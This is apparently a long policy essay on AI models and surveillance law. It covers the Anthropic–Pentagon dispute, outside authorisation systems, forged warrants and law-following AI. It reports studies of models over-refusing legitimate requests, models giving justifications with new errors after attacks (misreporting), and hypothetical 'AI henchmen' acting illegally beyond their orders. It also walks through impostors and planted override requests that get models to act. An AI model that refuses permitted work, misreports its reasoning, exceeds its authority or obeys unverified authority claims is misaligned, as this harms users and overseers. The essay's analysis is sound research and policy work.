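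Suppose an FBI agent asks Claude to assemble everything available about one American whom the Bureau suspects of fraud. This is domestic surveillance but not mass surveillance, so the limit seems to allow it. Yet Amodei worries that AI can create "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", which is exactly what the agent is asking for. The FBI could also make ten thousand such requests, and a model that received each in a separate conversation would have no information about the others. Even a single request could cover many people. If the suspect has 100 contacts and each of them has another 100, a model that investigates everyone within two steps could collect data on about 10,000 people. The limit also doesn't cover the estranged spouse or the NSA employee who looks up a love interest, so those cases need other rules.

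Ten thousand location records bought from a broker are harder to classify. A phone that reports its position every five minutes produces 288 records a day, so ten thousand records could cover about five weeks of one person's life, or they could be one record each from ten thousand phones near a protest. Most people would call only the second "mass surveillance", which suggests that the rule should count people rather than records. The purpose also matters. A city planner might ask how many of the phones crossed a bridge, while a police department might ask which phones spend the night at which addresses.

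Wittes would make the rule clearer by limiting "surveillance" to the covert acquisition of bulk data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process. His definition would cover satellite images and other data as well as communications, but not the analysis of data that the government already has. He worries that a ban on analysis would block studies of vaccination patterns, or a map of where Americans live in an area the military might bomb. But under his definition, an agency could secretly buy the location records and then give them to Claude to analyse, which is close to Amodei's own example of what the limit should prevent. Amodei mainly argues that analysis has become easy, so a rule that covers only acquisition misses most of the problem.

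A rule about what Claude produces might work better. Claude could count phones on a bridge or map where Americans live, but it would not return names, home addresses or movement histories for large numbers of people who are not individually suspected of anything. Claude could often apply this rule from the request alone. The rule would still block some good requests, such as one for a list of Americans to evacuate from a war zone.

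The third case is an NSA analyst who asks Claude to summarise a store of foreign intercepts collected under Section 702. The store is large and contains many Americans' messages, but Wittes does not consider the collection "mass surveillance" because it has individual targets. Anthropic's policy also permits foreign intelligence analysis, so the summary is probably allowed. If the analyst then searches the same store for one American by name, the search is domestic but not mass. If the analyst pastes in the names of 5,000 American activists, the search is both domestic and mass.

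Wittes also considers letting Claude work on communications surveillance that a statute authorises, such as collection under Section 702, but not on surveillance under Executive Order 12333. He rejects this because the order also restricts the collection of Americans' data, and because much surveillance involves no communications. The rule would also have been difficult to apply when Section 702 lapsed in June, because a model would have had to decide whether collection under the transition provisions still counted as authorised by statute.

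Anthropic's limit covers only domestic surveillance, so it also leaves out most of the world's population. It would not have covered the NSA's recording of nearly every mobile call in the Bahamas, which was mass surveillance by any ordinary definition. Bahamians' calls are no less private than Americans' calls, though one reason to treat Americans differently is that a government can use what it learns from watching its own voters and opponents to stay in power.

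### Whether a company should be able to say no

Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. This repeats the argument for deference that elected officials, not companies, should decide how to defend the country.

Supporters reply that refusing to sell a product for some use does not forbid the use. Wittes points out that the government can buy a different product, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The supporters' reply is a good one while only one leading developer has the limit. If all of them adopted it, the government might have no comparable model to buy, and the limit would be much more like a veto.

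Allowing exceptions to a limit can also give the company that set it a veto over individual operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if the company had judged requests by phone during an operation, it would have been making decisions about that operation. A limit that has no exceptions and that both sides know in advance interferes less with command, even though it is stricter.

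The appeal to elected government is also weaker for secret programmes, because voters cannot assess them. FIRE notes that even a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court admitted that it was hard to get full accounts of surveillance programmes and to check that the government was following the rules.

It is unclear whether the limit blocks much lawful work. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If he is right, the Pentagon would have given up almost nothing except the principle by accepting the limit. Wittes suspects that the Pentagon already has uses in mind that the limit forbids. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, the limit had not held back the military's use of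 Claude. However, the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. These statements don't show how many legitimate surveillance requests the limit would block.

Vagueness is the most serious of these objections for a model. Defenders can fairly point out that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable" searches, is vague too. But judges have published many decisions on what that word means, and they hear arguments from both sides. The parties' lawyers can discuss a vague contract before anyone acts. A model has to answer straight away, often without knowing the purpose of the request. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing examples of what it would allow and forbid, including cases like the three above.

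### The designation and the two court cases

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted no usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would otherwise designate it a "supply chain risk", a legal label for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

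Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had written the risk assessment behind the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

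The Pentagon relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed in both on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and acted without first giving it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute on the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system.

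Technical evidence mattered in her ruling. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that a Claude model does not change after delivery, that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found no concrete reason to believe this. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

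The other statute covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may manipulate a product's design to disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend the designation made under it, and upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He cited the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, tasks Claude had refused, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. He rejected the free-speech claim because, in the majority's view, the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not to its support for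 AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Lin had given the same kind of evidence less weight. The commercial model had refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began with an unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is a problem for any developer that wants its model to refuse some surveillance whoever asks. The majority treated restrictions inside the model as part of the security risk, so training the model to refuse firmly could help the Pentagon justify excluding the developer. Putting the limit in the contract instead might not protect the developer either, since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop a contractual limit on surveillance.

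The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban across the government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Congress could also intervene. A defence bill pending in July would have barred the government from designating a US company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

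## The view that authority should be checked outside the model

Supporters of this view would leave it to ordinary security software to check whether, for example, a particular detective has a warrant. A system outside the model establishes who the requester is and what they may do, and the model acts within those permissions. A contract that allows every lawful use doesn't help a model find out whether the detective has a warrant, and neither does a ban on mass surveillance. Banks, hospitals and police forces already control access to their files with such systems, so this approach needs less invention than the others. Someone must still build the system, connect it to the right records and run it honestly.

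### Identity and permission are separate questions

Text in a conversation doesn't prove identity, because anyone can type "I am an FBI agent" or paste in a convincing letterhead. More text doesn't help much, since a well-read impostor could answer questions about Bureau procedure. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) found that some models reject a stranger's claim to a privileged identity and later accept it without outside evidence.

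Proof of identity therefore has to come from a system that neither the user nor the model can write to. The restriction on the model matters because AI agents keep notes, and a model's guess that someone is "probably law enforcement" could end up in the same file as facts that another system has checked. A later step might then treat the guess as a checked fact.

Security engineers also distinguish authentication, checking who someone is, from authorisation, checking what that person may do. The NSA employees who looked up their love interests would have passed any authentication test, because they were NSA employees. Most of the hard surveillance cases are about authorisation, so a secure login solves only the easier part of the problem.

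### How an outside check would work

For example, the detective whose warrant covers one month of messages about a burglary signs in through an identity provider, the service that manages an organisation's accounts. The service checks a smart card and a PIN, then issues a digitally signed statement that this person is a detective in the burglary unit. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, so a user can't create one by typing.

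A policy engine then decides what the detective may see. This program applies the organisation's written access rules to the requester's role, the stated purpose and the data requested. Here the rules require a warrant for the contents of messages. The engine finds the case in the police files and the warrant in a court's records, and approves access to one account for one month.

The model receives the result as a record, through a channel separate from the conversation. Each entry needs a value, an issuer, a level of assurance (how thoroughly the issuer checked) and an expiry time. The record for the burglary case might look like this:

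| Entry | Value | Issuer | Assurance | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Detective, burglary unit | Police identity provider | High: smart card and PIN | End of shift |
| Case | Burglary 26-0417 | Police case system | Medium: a supervisor opened the file | When the case closes |
| Target | One named email account | Court | High: signed warrant | If the court withdraws the warrant |
| Dates of messages | 1 to 31 March 2026 | Court | High: signed warrant | If the court withdraws the warrant |
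| Approving official | A named magistrate judge | Court | High: signed warrant | If the court withdraws the warrant |
| Purpose | Identify an accomplice | The detective | Low: the detective typed it in | End of shift |

Suppose the detective asks the model to report everyone the account holder met between February and April. The role, case and target all match, but the record covers only March. Ideally the mail system would give the model only the March messages. If the model already has the whole archive, it should report only on March and explain that February and April are outside the permitted range.

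The detective may be acting in good faith, perhaps with a second warrant that hasn't reached the system yet. A useful reply therefore names the missing approval and who could add it. If the detective answers that the judge extended the dates this morning, the model should wait for the record to change, because that sentence is only another claim. (How much such a claim should count when no record exists is a harder question.)

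Real warrants are more complicated than the table. An email sent on 2 March may have a whole February conversation quoted beneath it, and a date range alone doesn't settle whether the detective may read that part. Federal rules also require officers to carry out a warrant within a set time of at most 14 days, but for electronic data this limits when they seize or copy it, not when they read it. A policy engine that treated the deadline as the end of all permission would stop the detective from reading files they may lawfully read.

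The system's main advantage is that people can update it. When Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, an agency's lawyers could have updated a policy engine once, and every connected model would then have used the new legal position, whatever its training data contained.

### Whether models follow the permissions they receive

An experiment on hiring gives some evidence. Recruitment resembles surveillance in that the legitimacy of an instruction depends on who gives it. An ordinary recruiter may assess a candidate, but only certain administrators may waive a job requirement.

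In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four freely downloadable models 56 CVs to screen. A user without the necessary permission told the models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the models had only the hiring rule, they complied 65% of the time. When the prompt also contained the user's ID and a list of who could make exceptions, they complied 6% of the time. The rate fell to about 1% when software also replaced the spaces in the user's text with a special character, so that the models could distinguish it from the organisation's instructions.

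A flat ban on exceptions also cut the rate to 6%, but it would block the administrators too. With both permissions and marking, three of the four models carried out every authorised request. Users who typed a false administrator ID mostly failed, and one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, refused every unauthorised request.

This is encouraging, but the experiment tested only part of the system. The researchers put each user's role into the prompt and did not test whether an impostor could log in. They also relied on the models themselves to enforce permissions. Even if only 1% of attempts succeed, a determined user who keeps rewording the request may get through, and the experiment did not include attackers who adapt. Roy and colleagues conclude that the surrounding application must enforce permissions for important actions. In the detective's case, the mail system should withhold the February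 messages even if the model would agree to read them.

The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on a model's account of its own actions. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, the model's justification contained a new error. In one case, it described a candidate as meeting requirements that the model had previously marked as unmet. A supervisor who read only the model's explanation of a search could be misled in the same way, so the log should come from the database.

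Permissions can also get distorted on the way to the model. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that AI agents often drop the label "unverified" when they pass on a claim of authorisation, and that models checking the request then approve risky actions more often. An agency could reduce this risk by passing the authorisation record as a fixed data field that no model may rewrite.

### Forged warrants and stolen accounts

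Technology companies already receive demands for data from officials they have never met, and some of the demands are fake. Ukani, Greer and colleagues report in *WarrInt* that a US warrant has no built-in feature showing it is genuine. Courts keep most such warrants sealed, so a clerk may not even confirm that one exists. No central register lists the country's more than 1.2 million sworn officers, and companies rely on clues such as an email address ending in fbi.gov. Their staff typically spend a few minutes reviewing each order. In September 2023 Verizon received a forged warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker.

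Emergency requests are easier to fake. Federal law lets companies hand over data without a court order when they believe in good faith that someone may die or suffer serious injury, and the urgency discourages checking. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were sending such requests from hacked government email accounts. One seller offered government email addresses, guidance on making the requests and real stolen subpoenas. PayPal refused a forged request that included a case number for a supposed child-trafficking investigation.

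Martin (2026) reports in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* that Revolut, a British financial technology company, gave customers' data to fraudsters who had written from a genuine government address. They appear to have targeted wealthy customers, many of them in cryptocurrency businesses. The address did not establish that an official was using it or that the official had authority to ask for the data.

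The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority it supposedly came from. A reply to a hacked account will reach the hacker, so the company needs to find the authority's contact details independently. An AI system with an emergency override would have the same weakness. An agency could require a named duty officer to issue the emergency record, make the record expire within hours and have someone else review it the next day.

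For ordinary warrants, Ukani and colleagues propose a barcode. After a judge signs, the court's software reads the words on each page and their positions, signs this information with a secret key and prints it as a barcode on an extra page. The company scans the document, and its software highlights any words that have changed. A standard digital signature on the whole file would too easily become invalid, because clerks add case numbers and stamps after the judge signs, and people still print, fax and rescan warrants. In tests the system identified every attempted forgery. Federal courts don't yet have a system for issuing signing keys and would have to set one up before using the barcodes.

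A policy engine could read the same barcode, which would make a pasted warrant much better evidence. But the barcode authenticates only the document. Someone could still present a stolen warrant as their own, so the engine would also need to check that the requester was an officer on the case.

### What a genuine credential leaves open

A credential is evidence of identity or role that a system other than the model issues and checks. Even a perfect credential can't establish that the user's stated purpose is true. An FBI agent can select "foreign intelligence" from a menu and then search for a political donor. The policy engine can require a written reason, compare it with the case file and save it for auditors, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it.

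The policy engine also can't establish that the facts justify the search. The detective's record shows that a judge found probable cause, but the judge relied on an officer's sworn statement, which may have been mistaken or dishonest, and the engine can't reinvestigate the burglary.

The approval itself may be unlawful. A policy engine could have issued a valid record for every interception under President Bush's secret programme, with the president as the approving official. The agency that wants the search will often also run the engine and can change its rules. For a programme like that one, checking authority outside the model is little different from deferring to the government.

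The outside check is more effective against individuals who break their agency's rules. An analyst who wanted to look up an ex-partner would need a case number and perhaps a supervisor's approval, or would have to invent a reason in writing.

### Making secret approvals easier to check

Cryptographers have proposed ways to hold the approving court accountable while an investigation stays secret. *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), describes a protocol by Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and colleagues. It lets an investigator read a phone record only if a court has issued an order for it and published a sealed version. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it to show which record it covered. A court could still approve an unjustified search, but it could not later claim to have approved a different one. For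 orders that need no judge, a senior FBI official could take the court's role, which would make the check much less independent.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) focuses on detecting misuse afterwards. In the proposed system, a judge who signs an order also posts a "commitment" to a public ledger. The commitment is a string of characters that hides the order's contents but prevents anyone from changing them later. When the police send a request to a company, they post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the request matches an order without revealing either. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The public could then spot a logged request with no matching order, without learning whom the police were investigating.

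The paper cites the case of a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. The forged orders would have had no genuine commitments on the ledger, so the prosecutor could not have produced valid proofs for them.

Other proposals differ in who does the checking. Frankle and colleagues' ledger lets the public check directly, whereas a scheme they describe by Bates and colleagues would keep encrypted copies of wiretapped calls for courts and other auditors. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* addresses the secret rulings of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Under their approach, an agency could prove that its recorded actions were consistent with a ruling the public can't read, but not that the ruling was correct.

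No ledger can force people to record what they did. If the police and a company agreed to post nothing, the ledger would contain no sign of the search. Frankle and colleagues would then rely on a judge to ask for the missing proof when the data turned up as evidence in court. This works much less well for intelligence searches, because few of them lead to a trial. Collection under Executive Order 12333 is harder still to check, because there is no judge's order to post.

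### Developers check the customer more than the task

AI developers already run restricted-access programmes for cybersecurity, where legality also depends on permission. A security tester may legally break into a company's network only with the company's permission. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. Since 6 October, vetted security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks.

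OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work such as analysing malware and a Red tier for advanced security testing. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September they have had to sign in with a passkey tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They can apply only for Blue, because OpenAI reserves Red for approved organisations, with a few exceptions. In 2025, OpenAI announced a similar programme for biology that offers a less restricted model to vetted institutions in fields such as biodefence.

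Daybreak has several features of the authority record. OpenAI approves a particular organisation, whose administrators then choose which staff or projects get access. Even after approval, someone must turn on the reduced refusals. But the approval doesn't name the system the user may attack, and OpenAI makes users responsible for having permission to test it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

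A surveillance version of Daybreak would verify that a user is a detective but take the detective's word about the warrant. In cybersecurity, a developer could partly solve this problem by asking the network's owner to confirm the test, for instance by placing a code on the owner's website. The target of a secret search can't be asked to confirm it, so a court or another official would have to.

Access programmes also give power to whoever decides who qualifies. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 only to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. An administration that disliked a newspaper or a civil-liberties group could keep it off the approved list without banning anything.

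The same month, the administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline. The company probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. An agency would face a similar problem with the people it searches for, because no register lists every US person. When an analyst enters a stranger's email address, the policy engine may have to rely on the analyst's guess about which rules apply.

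## The view that the model should refuse unlawful requests itself

A policy engine offers little protection when the agency running it is breaking the law. People have sometimes provided protection in such cases, as James Comey did in 2004 when he declined to certify President Bush's surveillance programme. Some legal scholars want AI models to be able to do the same. The model would work out what the law requires and refuse an unlawful request, even if the requester had a valid login and a supervisor's approval.

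### The argument for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two other legal scholars, makes the fullest case for this view. It defines AI agents as systems that can do computer work as well as a human expert. A law-following AI is an agent that refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful ones, but otherwise stays loyal to its principal. The article proposes that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that obey those duties in high-stakes settings such as government.

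The argument is that an illegal government surveillance programme has always needed analysts to run the searches, engineers to maintain the database and lawyers to sign the paperwork, any of whom might refuse, resign or call a reporter. If agencies replace these people with agents that do whatever they are told, that obstacle disappears. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". An AI henchman could act illegally even when its orders are lawful and it has no bad intentions of its own. If told to find out who leaked a document, it might break into a journalist's email because that was the quickest way to get the answer.

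Courts could in theory punish the officials afterwards, but this threat is weak against governments. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, the government commonly pays the damages for those who lose, and a president can pardon federal crimes. Victims of secret surveillance may never learn that they have grounds to sue. The threat is weaker still against software, which does not fear prison or disgrace. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge, England, in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether liability would be enough to control private companies' agents, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

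Another argument is that legislatures and courts have a more legitimate claim than a company to restrain an elected government. A developer that trained its model to refuse whatever the developer considers wrong would be restraining that government according to its own morals. Law is also written down in a fairly small set of sources, it is usually more precise than moral principles, and courts exist to settle disputes about it.

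This view answers the objection that nobody elected Anthropic, but it allows what Anthropic most wanted to prevent. Dario Amodei complains that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up, and a law-following agent would carry out that surveillance. It would also follow rules that the executive wrote for itself without a vote in Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues partly avoid this second problem by concentrating on "core parts of constitutional and criminal law", which no president can rewrite alone. But many of the rules that protect Americans from improper searches are in the FBI's guidelines, court-approved procedures and Executive Order 12333, and an agent that enforced only the core would ignore them.

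### An agent needs facts about its principal as well as the law

Some orders are illegal no matter who gives them. Nobody may forge a judge's signature or blackmail a senator with her private messages, so an agent can refuse such orders based on the request alone. Surveillance requests are harder to judge because a detective's search is lawful with a warrant and normally unlawful without one. An agent can't determine from legal knowledge alone whether a judge signed the warrant.

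O'Keefe and colleagues list the main tasks of a law-following agent as finding the applicable laws, reasoning about them, tracking changes and consulting lawyers in hard cases. For surveillance requests, the agent also has to establish who its principal is, why the principal wants the information and who approved the search. Without these facts, even an agent that knows Fourth Amendment law well could help a stalker with a convincing cover story or refuse a detective with a real warrant.

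Human officials also rely on other people's word. A new NSA analyst doesn't reread the surveillance court's order before each search. But the analyst knows their colleagues, may have heard that the "target" is somebody's ex-wife, and can ask the legal office about it. An AI agent has only the information that people and connected systems give it, and a dishonest official can choose much of that information. Law-following AI is supposed to help most when the principal is untrustworthy, which is also when the principal's account of the facts is least reliable.

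An agent would do much better with a credential and an authorisation record from an outside system. Without them, it could demand proof of every fact, which would block a lot of lawful work, or believe every claim that nothing contradicts, which would let any competent liar use it to break the law. The outside system and the agent's own judgement would also catch different errors. An outside system could have passed President Bush's programme as properly approved, but an agent that knew FISA could have noticed, without being told anything secret, that the record contained no court order.

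### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers already give their models written guidance about the law. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and why, and which Anthropic uses in training. It covers the general-access models, so Claude Gov may work under different guidance. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026.

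In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude that it usually cannot verify who it is talking to. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across that whole group. Claude should still consider a reason it cannot verify, because the reason makes some explanations more likely and because a person who lies to get help takes on part of the blame. Anthropic lists privacy, freedom from undue surveillance and the rule of law among the many things Claude should weigh, but does not rank them.

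Anthropic reasons about illegitimate power much as O'Keefe and colleagues do. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as some of those others might have. It asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining or using power through a fair process, whether courts, voters or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on what current law requires. The absolute ban covers only help with extreme and illegitimate seizures of control, and an ordinary improper search is far less serious than that.

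OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. Its models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Rules at the top, or "root", level bind everyone below. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that the root level now puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws. He also found that OpenAI's "red lines" had not changed. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these included a commitment that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, with no exception for foreigners. The amended Pentagon contract is narrower because it protects only US persons and nationals.

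Suppose someone in an ordinary chat claims to be a detective on a burglary case, attaches a suspect's mail archive and asks for a list of everyone the suspect met in March. Claude would have to consider that detectives, jealous spouses and stalkers might all send this message. An OpenAI model would start from the rules on private information and applicable law, which the user cannot waive, but those rules don't settle the matter because the search's legality depends on the warrant. The revised Spec's new subsection on using context is mainly about working out what people want and helps less with judging whether they are telling the truth. Either model would probably need to ask for more information before it could justify helping. If a police force had deployed the model and its system prompt described the users as detectives with warrants, both documents would give it good reason to help.

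The documents differ more when the requester's identity is clear and the purpose is the problem. For example, an agency might ask which donors to an opposition candidate have been meeting journalists, and attach a legal opinion approving the search. Claude could refuse because the search would help those in power escape accountability, even if the legal opinion was correct. An OpenAI model could refuse if it concluded that the search was illegal or amounted to persecution, but it has less room to act on its own view of what is good for democracy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what benefits society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a variant of the legitimacy argument for law-following AI.

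OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz thinks the revision often fails to teach this, because many of its new examples have obvious answers. A model needs hard examples for cases like a surveillance request that comes with a plausible story but no paperwork.

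Models also don't always follow their guidance. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models' compliance percentages were in the mid-to-high 80s. Those tests covered the whole Spec at the time, so the rate for surveillance requests could be higher or lower.

### How well models reason about law

A lack of legal knowledge is probably no longer the main obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal reasoning tasks. When researchers gave models law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned at best a B in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 was earning some A+ grades by spring 2025. Developers have released stronger models since.

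Exams are a poor guide to surveillance work in one respect, because the examiner supplies the facts. A student reads that Officer Jones had a warrant for the garage and has to say whether she could search the car. An agent has to establish such facts itself, including whether Officer Jones exists. The workshop's participants had other doubts about the evidence. Test questions can leak into training data, results for one country's law may not carry over to another's, and judges' published opinions often leave out part of the reasoning behind the decision.

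Models may also learn the wrong idea of what is reasonable. The proceedings describe research on negligence in which human jurors cared more about how common a precaution was than about its cost and effectiveness. Language models had the same bias. "Unreasonable" means something different in the Fourth Amendment, but a similar bias would be dangerous there. An agent might approve a search because agencies run such searches every day.

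*Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested something closer to daily police work. The researchers wrote 75 questions of the kind an officer might think through before a shift, mostly about investigations, and drew the answers from a set of 1,602 Korean National Police Agency manuals. GPT-4 and unspecified versions of Gemini and Claude answered the questions without the manuals. Police experts and an AI judge then scored the answers from 1 to 5.

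The manuals' answers averaged 3.88 overall, against 3.06 for Gemini, 2.83 for Claude and 2.69 for GPT-4. The gap was wider for factual accuracy, where the manuals scored 4.15 and the models between 2.60 and 2.98. The models roughly matched the manuals on readability. An officer could therefore have received a clear, confident answer that left out a required step. Some answers contained no factual errors but lacked a warning about the risk of an unlawful arrest.

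These results are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the comparison was bound to favour the manuals because the judges used the manuals' answers as a guide. The AI judge's scores also agreed only moderately with the experts'. The more lasting lesson is that police work depends on local procedures that a model may never have learned in training, so an agency that wants its AI agent to follow them should give it the text.

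A model can also recognise a problem with authority and fail to act on it. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI model to help write 1,290 fictional requests in which a user wants to get round a rule. The rule is fair and properly applied in the control cases but has an obvious defect in the others. For example, the body that imposed the rule may have had no power to do so, the rule may be absurd, someone may be applying it unfairly, or the user may have a compelling reason to break it. One user is a journalist censored by an authoritarian government. They tested 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

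The models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade defective rules and 4.2% of requests to evade sound ones. They helped most often, 32.9% of the time, when the rule-maker lacked authority. Many of the remaining requests involved knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models also refused 59.6% of the requests that did not. These were over-refusals, meaning that the models should have helped.

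In 57.5% of the cases with defective rules, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, and it often declined to help anyway. That figure is probably too high, because the AI judge scoring the answers credited models with such reasoning more readily than human reviewers did. Being more willing to help did not make a model better at telling defective rules from sound ones. Grok-4 helped with 58% of requests to evade defective rules but also with a third of requests to evade sound ones.

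For law-following AI, some of these refusals are correct. An agent designed to obey the law should normally obey even an unfair parking rule. But a rule from a body that has exceeded its jurisdiction may have no legal force, and the agent needs to notice this and act on it. Pattison and colleagues tested requests from ordinary people trying to evade a rule, which is a different situation from an official giving an agent an unlawful order. Their cases were also designed to be obvious, and each request contained the facts the model needed, which a dishonest official would leave out.

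### Secret law and new law

Some of the law on surveillance is classified. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. In 2006 the surveillance court secretly accepted that this allowed the bulk collection of phone companies' records of Americans' calls. The public learned of this only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and in 2015 the Second Circuit held that the statute had never authorised the programme.

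An agent that knew only the public law in 2012 would probably have read the statute as not allowing the surveillance programme and refused to help. The appeals court later agreed with that reading, but at the time the agent would have been obstructing a programme that a court had approved. An agent with access to the secret orders would have had a good legal reason to take part. It would arguably have been following the law as it then stood, since people must normally obey a court's order until another court overturns it. If so, law-following AI would not have stopped one of the largest domestic surveillance programmes of recent decades.

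Secret opinions from the executive's own lawyers deserve less deference, because no judge has approved them. An agency might not accept this distinction. An executive order that President Trump signed in February 2025 makes the President's and the Attorney General's opinions on questions of law binding on executive-branch employees. If the same rule had applied to AI agents when John Yoo wrote his opinion that FISA could not restrict the president, they would have had to accept it, and a law-following AI would in effect have deferred to the government. Whoever writes a law-following requirement therefore has to specify whose interpretation counts.

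Agencies could give AI agents the relevant classified rulings, but the agencies would choose which ones. An agent might receive the opinion that approves a programme and never learn that another office had objected, and a developer without security clearance could not check whether anything had been left out.

Keeping up with new law is an easier problem. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to look up current statutes and cases with search tools instead of relying on training. On a classified network with no internet connection, the agency would need to keep a local copy of these sources up to date. The agent would also need more than the text of the main statute. When Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, the provision that kept existing orders in effect was in a separate part of the law, and an agent that looked up only the expiry date would have refused lawful searches.

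### Objections from the Cambridge workshop

People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Few drivers who approve of speed limits would want a car that reported them every time they sped. Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them loosely, and an agent that never made exceptions could make them much harsher than anyone intended. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly.

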